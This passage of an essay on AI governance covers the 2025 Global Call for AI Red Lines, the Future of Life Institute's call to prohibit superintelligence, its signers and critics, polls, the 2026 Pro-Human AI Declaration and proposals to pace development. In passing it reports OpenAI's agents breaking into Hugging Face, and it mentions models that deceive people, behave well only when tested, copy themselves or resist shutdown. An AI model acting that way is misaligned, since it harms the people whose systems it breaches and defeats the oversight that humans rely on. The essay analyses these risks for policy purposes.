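Chan sees signs of change. State media widely covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration cited such breakouts when he warned of "extreme loss of control". These incidents show a gap in the reasoning Chan attributes to Chinese policymakers. Even if Chinese companies are years from a takeoff, an American company might not be, and its runaway system would also threaten China. That gives Beijing a reason to want limits on American laboratories now, but little reason to slow its own.

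### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, a much larger group of more than 200 people took up the idea of red lines and published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* reported that the signatories included former heads of state, diplomats and Nobel laureates. Hinton signed, as did an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's chief information security officer. The article did not single out either company's chief executive.

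Some people involved in the dialogues also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its *Individual Signatories* list includes Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Tang Jie, described there as the founder of Z.ai, among the initial signers. Campaigners such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who want far more drastic measures than most IDAIS signers have endorsed, are also on the list.

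The signers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments for an international agreement on red lines that would be operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", "by the end of 2026". Like the Ditchley statement, the call presents loss of control as a forecast. According to the call, many experts warn that meaningful human control will become "increasingly difficult" to exert in the coming years.

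The drafters left the choice of red lines to governments, whereas the Beijing signers had chosen theirs themselves. The Verge gave bans on AI systems that copy themselves or impersonate people as examples. Leaving out specific lines probably made the call easier to sign, since a diplomat worried about impersonation and a researcher worried about self-copying could both support it. It also postponed the hard part, which is getting governments to agree on definitions exact enough for an inspector to enforce.

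The deadline now looks out of reach, because US-China talks that began in September are very unlikely to produce enforceable limits by December. The two countries held no official talks on AI between May 2024 and Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue, as Xiao recounts. At the UN meeting that summer, the American delegate stressed adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings. AI came up again when Xi spent three days at the White House in September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announced the result in *AISN #82*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, under the headline "The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI".

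Gillian Hadfield had described the need for such contacts two years earlier, when the New York Times interviewed her about the Venice dialogue. In the report, which Portside reposted, she asked "who are you going to call?" if someone detected models that were starting to improve themselves autonomously.

The closest the US and Chinese governments have come to accepting a red line was in November 2024, before the Global Call, when Xi and Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The agreement is clear and important, but it restricts what militaries may hand over to AI, not what companies may build. The two presidents also set up no inspections to verify compliance.

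## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The agreement between Xi and Biden left companies free to build whatever AI they could. On 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Its signers set two conditions for lifting the prohibition. The first was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second was "strong public buy-in".

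The Future of Life Institute put a short preamble above the demand. It says that AI tools may improve health and prosperity, but that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. It lists concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and the loss of freedom, dignity and control to national security risks and extinction. The stated purpose is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The Center for AI Safety gave almost the same reason for its one-sentence statement in 2023.

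### What the signers asked for

The signers did not name a government or international body that should impose the prohibition, or suggest how to enforce it. The prohibition also has no end date, unlike the six-month pause that the institute asked for in 2023. The words "not lifted before" set only a minimum, so a government could keep the ban after both conditions were met without contradicting the text.

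The ban would apply to development, so a company could not build a superintelligent system even to study it in a sealed laboratory. Ordinary AI would remain legal. The newsletter writer thezvi, who signed the statement, took the demand to cover any action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence coming into being". He pointed out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect the industry in that time.

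The signers disagreed on whether to call the proposal a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch, quotes Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. It also quotes Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, as saying that "experts want to ban it". Tegmark's description is closer to the statement's wording. Russell was probably thinking of something like the rule that nobody may sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, which few people would call a ban on medicine.

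### "Will be" and "can be"

Several news reports changed the first condition. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* first described a consensus that such technologies "can be created" safely, although it quoted the exact words three paragraphs later. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported a ban lasting until the technology "can be deployed safely", which also replaces development with deployment. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) said the signers wanted "an end" to development, and quoted a sentence from the press release as if it came from the statement. The institute's staff had encouraged such changes by leaving the scientific consensus out of that sentence and asking only that the technology be "reliably safe and controllable".

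The choice between "can be" and "will be" affects when the ban could end. Suppose researchers discover a method that keeps a superintelligent system under human control but doubles the cost of training. Experts could then agree that superintelligence can be built safely. They could not agree that it will be if three companies are racing to build it and one is likely to skip the expensive method. A ban worded with "can be" could end when somebody published the method, while one worded with "will be" would have to stay until somebody made every developer use it.

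The words "will be" make enforcement relevant to a statement that doesn't mention it. Scientists would also have to forecast how companies and governments will behave, a subject on which computer scientists have no special authority. Yann LeCun's "If it's dangerous, we won't build it" is a forecast of this kind.

### How the text implies that control is unsolved

The signers implied that control is unsolved, without stating it, by calling for a prohibition until there is a scientific consensus on safety and control and the public consents. But signing did not require believing that control is unsolved. Someone who was sure that scientists already knew how to control a superintelligence, and agreed about it, could still sign because the public had not consented. The demand for consensus would also be unmet if experts were evenly divided, so a signer need not believe that most experts think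 the problem is unsolved.

In the first condition, "it" refers to the development of superintelligence, so "controllably" strictly describes how superintelligence is built. Most readers will assume that the finished system has to be controllable too, and the drafters surely meant that.

People speaking for the statement were blunter. In a later debate, transcribed in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark said there was "broad scientific consensus" that the control and alignment problems are "not solved yet". The press release attributes a similar view to leading AI experts. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. He was mistaken, because the statement's definition covers only performance, and its first condition leaves the question of control to scientists.

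### What "broad scientific consensus" could mean

If the ban became law, somebody would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus. The statement does not specify who would count as a scientist, how many would have to agree, or who would announce the result.

The natural candidates to count are machine learning researchers, but many of those who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. Tegmark would exclude them. In the debate he wanted independent experts "who don't have money on the line" to make decisions on powerful AI. Excluding company researchers would remove a conflict of interest but also a good deal of knowledge. It is also unclear whether to count security engineers, philosophers, economists or political scientists, though the words "will be" are a reason to include the last two, who study how companies behave.

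The share of experts needed for a "broad" consensus is also undefined. It is presumably less than all of them, since otherwise one dissenter could keep the ban in force. If eighty of a hundred specialists expected the project to go safely and twenty thought that people would probably lose control, the eighty would be a broad consensus on most scientific questions. But the twenty would be predicting an irreversible disaster, and a cautious government might reasonably wait until more of them had changed their minds. The specialists would also have to agree on what probability counts as "safely". In the debate, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies could legally launch superintelligence with no equivalent of a drug regulator. His opponent, the policy analyst Dean Ball, put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. These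 are estimates of slightly different things, but they are too far apart for any definition of consensus to include both men.

The best-known existing procedure belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations' weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. An IPCC assessment works roughly like this:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the panel's elected leadership chooses the authors from among them.
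2. The authors assess published research instead of doing their own. They grade their findings with fixed terms, so that "very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%.
3. Outside experts and then governments comment on the drafts, and the authors answer the comments in writing.
4. Delegates from the member governments approve the summary line by line, in a meeting where the authors can object to any wording that contradicts the underlying report.

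A selected group of authors judges the evidence for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and governments endorse the judgement. Nobody polls climate scientists, so there is no need to decide what share of them must agree. The process is also slow. The panel wrote in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on the climate, but it did not call that influence unequivocal until 2021.

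A similar panel could probably judge whether superintelligence can be built safely, but would find it much harder to judge whether it will be. The IPCC works out the consequences of several emissions scenarios without predicting how much carbon dioxide people will emit, and leaves the choice to governments. An AI panel working in the same way would report that superintelligence would be safe if developers took certain precautions, and somebody else would have to judge whether developers would take them. The panel would also have less evidence. Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature records, but nobody has ever built a superintelligent system, and much of the evidence about the most advanced existing AI systems is in company files. If the panel's reports needed line-by-line approval, any government that preferred to keep the ban could refuse to approve the sentence declaring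 the consensus needed to lift it.

The second condition, "strong public buy-in", is no more precise. It could mean a referendum, a legislative vote or a favorable opinion poll, and the drafters did not say whether they meant the public of one country or of the whole world.

### Who signed

The number of signers rose quickly. CyberScoop and AFP reported more than 700 at the launch, while Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, citing CNBC and other media, gave more than 800 for the same day. By the end of that day, the institute was advertising more than 15,000. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 in a newsletter around the end of October. The institute's own October newsletter, Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gave "almost 65,000" in its text, despite the headline. On 26 July 2026 the total was 71,390,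 including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

About nine-tenths of the signatures came in the first weeks, so the total reflects the reach of a well-publicised launch and doesn't indicate whether support has grown or shrunk since. It is also a poor guide to expert opinion, because anyone could sign.

AI scientists are a small but impressive part of the list, which includes Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao. All four had already signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so their signatures show their continued concern more than any growth in the number of worried scientists. According to the newsletter, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, which is more surprising because the ban would affect their employers. So did two people who have run AI companies, Emad Mostaque, formerly of Stability AI, and Peng Zhang,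 presumably the Zhipu chief executive who had signed in Beijing in 2024.

Other signatories are distinguished in other fields. The launch press release listed five Nobel laureates, including Hinton, and the newsletter later listed eight. The others in the press release include the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the anti-nuclear campaign that won the 2017 Peace Prize. Acemoğlu's signature may carry a good deal of weight on unemployment, but the prizes do not make any of these four an authority on whether engineers can control an AI system.

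The list is unusual for its public figures, who show that opposition to superintelligence has spread across political and religious lines. They include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI. Other signatories include Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the businessman Richard Branson, and the musicians will.i.am and Kate Bush.

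They also signed for different reasons. Tegmark, who had spoken to many of the first signers, said that loss of control was central for Mullen, who saw the overthrow of the government as a national security threat whether a foreign power or a superintelligence was responsible. Bannon worried about workers becoming dependent on handouts. Some of the faith leaders thought that superintelligence would harm human dignity.

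The signers also disagreed about whether the ban should ever end. Bengio spoke of what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he presumably expects that to happen one day. Moore called building superintelligence "immoral" and "completely unnecessary", an objection that a scientific consensus on safety would only partly answer. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed although he would have written a different statement.

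### Objections to the text

Dean Ball was the statement's most persistent critic. He had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He told Tegmark in his opening remarks that "the concept of a ban and of superintelligence in general is just quite nebulous". He argued that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it in a way that also outlawed useful machines. He gave the example of a system that had solved the open problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and become better than anybody at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think it would be inherently dangerous.

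Tegmark gave two answers. The first was that voters and legislators often agree that something should be forbidden before lawyers work out the terms. People could oppose child pornography, for example, without settling whether a child is someone under 16 or under 18. He said "the vagueness was not a bug, but a feature", because the aim was to create the political will that would get policy experts involved. His second answer was that a law need not define superintelligence. Regulators would list the outcomes that society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the government or help for terrorists making bioweapons, and each company would have to persuade independent experts that its system would not cause them.

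The first answer is a good defence of the statement, but it lets each signer imagine a different law, so the signatures do not show support for any particular one. The second answer describes a different policy. The regulator would approve systems one at a time, without waiting for scientific consensus or public support, and would cover many systems that are far from superintelligent. Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime.

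Ball's example is less damaging than he thought, because the preamble defines superintelligence as outperforming everybody at essentially all cognitive tasks, and his imagined machine might still be poor at many of them. The more serious problem is the word "development", because an inspector would have to decide whether a training run might produce superintelligence before anyone knew what it would produce. Thezvi's reading, "a substantial chance", is a sensible test, but somebody would still have to estimate that chance.

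Other critics expected the ban to be permanent. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that neither condition "can be cleanly met", so the statement "functionally encodes a permanent ban" while looking cautious and reasonable. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology since fire had met such criteria. Ball thought the first condition was nearly circular because "you have to actually build the thing to some extent" to learn whether superintelligence is safe.

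In an exchange quoted by thezvi, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signers had just written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how existing research would continue. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had supposed that the drafters added the conditions as a compromise to please people like Ball. But thezvi doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. Tegmark gave the example of nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor.

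Reactor designers, though, can draw on well-understood physics and decades of experience with earlier reactors. The equivalent for AI would be research on weaker systems, which the statement would still allow. The dispute therefore depends on whether methods that control weaker systems would also work on a system more capable than its makers. If they would, scientists could gather the evidence without building superintelligence, and the circularity Ball describes would not arise. Otherwise, he is right that the ban would never be lifted. But then the only way to test the methods would be to build the system, and the first failure might be irreversible. Most signers would presumably be content with a ban that prevented that.

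Ball was most worried about the power needed to enforce a ban. He argued that somebody would still have to do the research that might one day allow the ban to be lifted, and only a "specially sanctioned group" would be allowed to do it. The result would be "a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". His nightmare about AI was tyranny, with a few people controlling the decisive tool, and he thought licensing made that more likely. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and described the text as a "Stop AI" letter.

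In reply, thezvi argued that Ball and Krishnan offered only two options, building superintelligence as soon as possible or handing unchecked power to a global organisation, and that people could oppose the first without endorsing the second. The blogger Scott Alexander, who defended the statement, asked why even the kind of enforcement Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. In the debate, Tegmark pointed out that governments already forbid private citizens to own hydrogen bombs and restrict the most dangerous virus research to special laboratories. He did not expect China to be an obstacle, because he thought the Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it.

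These replies show that a government can restrict a technology without becoming a tyranny, but Tegmark's argument requires more than his examples show. He thinks even one uncontrolled superintelligence would be too many, so a ban observed by most countries would not be enough. How intrusive a reliable worldwide ban would be depends on how many places could train such a system. If only a few enormous data centres can, inspectors could watch those and leave everybody else alone. If computing power becomes cheap enough for small groups, as Demis Hassabis feared when he rejected the 2023 pause, inspectors would need access to far more places, and Ball's worry would become much more serious.

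Ball also doubted that a ban was necessary, since he did not believe that OpenAI, Google or their competitors would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it either if they had understood what it did. He had earlier said, wrongly, that the drug caused more than a hundred thousand American babies to be born without arms or legs. It injured about ten thousand children, most of them born in other countries. The US Food and Drug Administration never approved it for morning sickness, so the true history supports Tegmark's case for a regulator better than his version does.

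### The poll

The institute published an opinion poll alongside the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The firm first showed respondents a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, Bryson Gillette, 2025). The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks.

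Afterwards, 64% wanted developers either never to build superhuman AI (30%) or to wait until someone had confirmed that "it can be controlled and made safe" (leaving about 34%). Another 16% were content with development through normal business or as fast as possible, and 16% were ambiguous. Respondents ranked the potential extinction of humanity and AI that becomes impossible to control among the strongest reasons not to develop superhuman AI, at 66% each. Still, 67% expected somebody to develop it.

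This is solid evidence that Americans are wary, and it also counts against the idea that the public would keep a ban forever. But the respondents were answering a different question from the one in the statement. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the 64% want "scientific agreement" on safety or no development at all. Bryson Gillette's description of the same answers doesn't mention scientists, and it uses "can be" where the statement uses "will be".

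Tegmark stretched the result further when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. That group includes people who were unsure and about 11% who were happy to let companies proceed through normal business.

The pollsters also found that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Of those who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 72% were in the cautious group on superhuman AI, against 49% of low scorers. Part of this difference is built into the test, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which are themselves reasons to worry. People who used AI daily or worked in the field were more supportive of unrestricted development, with 39% of daily users and 52% of people working in AI or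 machine learning in favor. An even larger share of those AI workers supported heavily regulated development, so some of them must have agreed with both.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

After the launch, the institute tried to turn the coalition of signers into a political movement. From 26 to 28 January 2026, its allies met in New Orleans to ratify principles they had drafted at several earlier workshops. In February, the institute began Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI rules with a budget of up to $8 million. The first round ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The principles came out on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

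*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the first organisations to support it. The list later grew to 908 people and 313 organisations. Bengio, Bannon and Rice again head the list, this time with Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division.

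The declaration repeats the demand for a prohibition as one of its 33 principles, under the heading "No Superintelligence Race", but changes the wording. The ban would last "until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. "Can" is weaker than the original verb, and journalists had already used it. Replacing "not lifted before" with "until" also suggests that the ban should end once the conditions are met. Nobody seems to have explained the changes, and the drafters may have thought that the new sentence read better.

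The declaration is stronger on control than the 2025 statement. It says that humanity "must remain in control" and that powerful systems need an off switch that people can use promptly. It also says that developers must not design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The first two prohibitions resemble the first red line from Beijing. The declaration calls for an independent review before development starts on highly autonomous systems whose controllability is not obvious. The Venice signers had generally required a safety case only at a later stage. These rules could apply to systems well short of superintelligence, so companies might have to obey them sooner than the ban.

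Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), published with the declaration, describes another survey, in which 1,004 likely voters chose between opposing statements on 19 and 20 February. Of these, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The rise from 64% the previous autumn isn't evidence of a trend, because pollsters asked a different group a different question in the earlier poll.

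Endorsing the declaration is also a looser commitment than signing the 2025 statement. The version from the New Orleans meeting says that signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so someone could sign it to support child protection while doubting the ban. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the largest American union federation, attached a supplement that affirms the principles' five headings and adds demands on collective bargaining, copyright and worker training. The supplement does not mention superintelligence.

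## Who did not sign the call for a prohibition

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023, but none of them signed the call to prohibit superintelligence two years later. Harrison Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, listed Altman and Amodei among those who had not signed, along with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. She found Altman's silence "striking" because he had signed similar warnings before. But the 2025 signers wanted governments to forbid what OpenAI was trying to build, while the 2023 statement did not call for anyone to stop anything.

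### The two lists side by side

| Person | Post in October 2025 | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto, emeritus | both |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | both |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | both |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | both |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project, formerly OpenAI | both |
| Emad Mostaque | Intelligent Internet, formerly Stability AI | both |
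| Sam Altman | OpenAI | only 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | only 2023 |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | only 2023 |
| Shane Legg | Google DeepMind | only 2023 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft AI | only 2023 |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | only 2025 |
| Elon Musk | xAI | neither |
| Yann LeCun | Meta | neither |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | 2023; 2025 unconfirmed |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | 2023; 2025 unconfirmed |

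Some of these entries are inferences. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), a tally of signers by company, lists nobody from the corporate leadership of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. That rules out Hassabis and presumably Legg, who co-founded DeepMind. The institute found no signers at Meta, where LeCun still worked. Yao was not among the three Turing Award winners the Center for AI Safety counted when it launched its 2023 statement, and Asia Business Daily reported that he and Zhang signed in 2025.

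The institute's press release and newsletter mention neither Sutskever nor Hendrycks. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, welcomed the new coalition in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* as the broadest ever to sign a letter about AI safety, but did not say whether he had joined it.

In this small sample, the five people who signed only the 2023 statement all held senior posts at companies developing AI in 2025. Of the six who signed both, only Mostaque held such a post. He had left Stability AI and was running a newer AI company, Intelligent Internet. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI when he signed the 2023 statement but had left by the time he signed the second.

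### What the company leaders were saying

On 28 October 2025, six days after the statement appeared, Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals. Such a researcher would not have to be superintelligent by the institute's definition, but an AI that does AI research is the most likely route to superintelligence.

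In early November OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this would take more technical work. The company accepted something close to the signers' condition on safety, but applied it to release, not development. It also argued that studying safety by experiment would help people decide whether the whole field should slow down. OpenAI's statement is probably the nearest thing to an explanation of why Altman did not sign.

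According to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, the organisers published his remark that superintelligence is "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" alongside the statement, as well as Musk's that it is "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Both remarks were about ten years old, and a hasty reader could have mistaken the two men for supporters.

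Hassabis was predicting that AI would match human cognitive abilities within five to ten years. In the launch coverage, neither he nor Legg explained why he had not signed the 2025 call. But Hassabis had objected to the pause letter because a moratorium would bind only those who signed it, and that objection also applies to a prohibition. Amodei had said in May 2025 that nobody could stop the train by stepping in front of it and that people could only steer it. He was talking mainly about lost jobs, so the remark is at best indirect evidence of what he thought about a ban.

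Suleyman wrote the fullest statement of an alternative. In early November he announced a new team at Microsoft to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and stays within limits that people set. He rejected building an unbounded, highly autonomous system, and admitted that nobody had a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system that kept getting smarter.

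A machine that diagnoses illness better than any doctor but is mediocre at most other things would not be a superintelligence under the 2025 definition. So Suleyman could perhaps have signed without giving up his plans, although the word "superintelligence" in his team's name would have made that awkward to explain. In March 2026 he did endorse the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which contains a softer version of the ban.

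Musk's position changed the most. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched xAI a few months later. In June 2025 he told an audience of young engineers that AI was coming whether or not he worked on it, and that he would rather take part than watch. This explains why he built a company, but not why he could not ask governments to restrain all AI companies, including his own.

### Employees who signed

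The institute counted fifteen current employees of the three leading American laboratories on the 2025 list: six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. It found none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The institute's newsletter had earlier mentioned at least one signer from Meta, so either the Meta signers had left the company or one of the two accounts is wrong. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, had also signed.

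Fifteen is far fewer than signed the first statement. By 31 May 2023, a day after its launch, the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories included more than fifty people from the same three laboratories, among them Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah and the leaders of alignment teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies had grown much larger by 2025, so the share of staff who signed fell even more than the number did.

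An OpenAI employee who signs a call to prohibit superintelligence is publicly asking the government to forbid their employer's stated goal. The fifteen employees who signed probably thought hard about it. But we can't infer that all their colleagues disagreed, because some may have supported a ban and kept quiet to protect their jobs, and others may never have seen the text.

### Rivals who might not stop

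Some people worry about superintelligence but still refuse to stop developing it. The most familiar reason they give is that others would continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American laboratories and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

Suppose two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company's first choice is to carry on while the other stops, its second is for both to stop, its third is for both to carry on, and its last is to stop alone. Whatever the other does, each company does better by carrying on. So both carry on, though both would have preferred that both stop.

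This is a good reason for Altman not to halt OpenAI's research by himself, but a poor reason not to sign the 2025 statement. Its signers called for a prohibition that would bind all companies at once, which a company that is really in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome. An executive who refuses to sign needs another reason, such as a belief that no government could enforce a ban.

Tristan Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology and signed both statements, questions whether the companies and countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. In comments that thezvi collected, he argued that neither America nor China "wins" by building something "vastly smarter than themselves that they demonstrably cannot control". If he is right, continuing while the others stop is not the best outcome for anyone.

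Whether a company would gain by breaking a ban depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it assigns a value of 100 to winning the race, 60 to everyone stopping, and minus 1,000 to losing control. If it carries on while the others stop, its expected value is 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, where *p* is its estimate of the chance of losing control. That exceeds 60 only when *p* is below about 3.6%. On these values, a company that shared Dean Ball's estimate of about 0.01% would gain by cheating. Amodei's 25% is for a broader category than loss of control, but a company that put the chance of losing control anywhere near that figure would be better off stopping if it knew that the others had stopped.

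If the others hadn't stopped, a party would face much of the danger anyway and might as well compete. So people who think the risk is large disagree mostly about trust, specifically whether each party could find out if the others were complying.

Pessimists think a ban would not hold. One commenter on thezvi's post expected it to last until secret military work in America or visible work in China made it obvious that someone had ignored it. Hassabis had a similar worry in 2023, and the worry grows more serious as computing power gets cheaper.

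Harris replied that countries can agree once they all recognise the danger. He cited Xi and Biden's promise to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which he said Xi had personally requested. But neither country seems to have wanted a machine to make those decisions, whereas both want better AI. The Chinese signatures on the 2025 list are a slightly better answer. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Peng Zhang all called for a prohibition that would apply to China too, and Peng Zhang runs Z.ai, which makes advanced models. However, Z.ai would have lost less from a ban than OpenAI because it was behind.

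Fear of rivals can also mislead. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. The comparison is apt, perhaps as he intended. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one, and the project continued after the Allies learned by the end of 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

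### Whether safety research needs the most capable systems

Anthropic has argued since its early years that a company has to build advanced models to learn how to make them safe, because some safety methods work only with capable models and some dangers appear only in them. For instance, researchers can ask one model to criticise another's answers, but they learn little if the critic is too weak to spot a mistake. Similarly, a model that cannot tell a test from ordinary use can't behave well just for the test, so nobody can study how to prevent that kind of deception until a model is capable of it.

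Ball complained that existing research could not continue under the 2025 text. If he were right, the prohibition would ban the work that could satisfy the signers' own condition.

But researchers could still study every system short of superintelligence, and the deceptive behaviour described above has already appeared in existing models. Ball told the blogger Scott Alexander that the arrangement Alexander had in mind sounded like "an entirely different policy outcome" from the one the statement suggested to him. He may well have objected more to his own reading of the statement than to Alexander's version.

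Anthropic's argument also doesn't fully justify what the company does, because it shows that safety researchers need capable models but not that they need a more capable one every few months. A laboratory could spend two years studying the model it already has. Its defenders would correctly object that by then the model would be out of date and the customers who pay for the research would have left. But competition causes both problems, and a prohibition binding on every company would remove much of that pressure.

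The argument from research is strongest when control methods work on every system up to some level and nobody knows whether they will work on the next. Somebody who thinks the next step is small will want to take it carefully and see what happens, while somebody who thinks the next system could escape will want strong theoretical reasons before anybody takes it. A commentator called Simeon took the stricter view in his reply to Ball. He argued that developers can prove a technology safe before they build it, and that governments already ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power in one body. His claim about existing bans is easy to accept, but his claim about proof is much harder to extend to a superintelligence.

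### Slowing down instead of stopping

By 2026 the leaders who had not signed were talking about "pacing", or slowing AI development by agreement without banning any particular kind of system. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt to each new level of capability. Amodei signed that month's *Pacing the Frontier* letter by employees of AI companies and argued for pacing at length in a September essay.

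Ball also signed the letter, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. After his dispute with the prohibition's supporters, he had joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures. In October 2025 he told them that he preferred practical, incremental work that improved outcomes "on the margin". The letter's request for tools that could slow development fits that preference fairly well.

Pacing could spare inspectors from judging whether a training run might produce a superintelligence. In one possible form, they would only have to check that no company had used more than an agreed amount of computing power that year. Governments could raise the limit the next year if things went well, and otherwise leave it unchanged. They would not need to agree on a definition of superintelligence, or on how likely it is to escape.

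Enforcing a slowdown would require much the same methods as enforcing a prohibition. Inspectors who can verify that a Chinese laboratory has slowed down can probably verify that it has stopped, and a laboratory that can hide a superintelligence project from them can also hide one that exceeds the agreed pace. Leaders who think a prohibition is unenforceable should therefore explain why a slowdown would be easier to enforce. They might answer that a company has less reason to cheat on a modest limit than on a complete ban, so governments could manage with weaker inspections.

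A slowdown also doesn't require anyone to solve the control problem before development reaches superintelligence. If the problem is still unsolved by then, a two-year delay will have helped only if people used the time well. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the 2026 letter, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Reactor operators keep a chain reaction within limits with control rods that they tested in advance. They can also shut it down altogether, and it's not obvious why AI developers should have less control than that.

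In 2025 thezvi anticipated this disagreement in his answer to Ball. He favoured incremental work but did not expect it to be enough on its own, and he saw no reason for it to stop people from saying publicly that nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

### A shared danger and a disputed remedy

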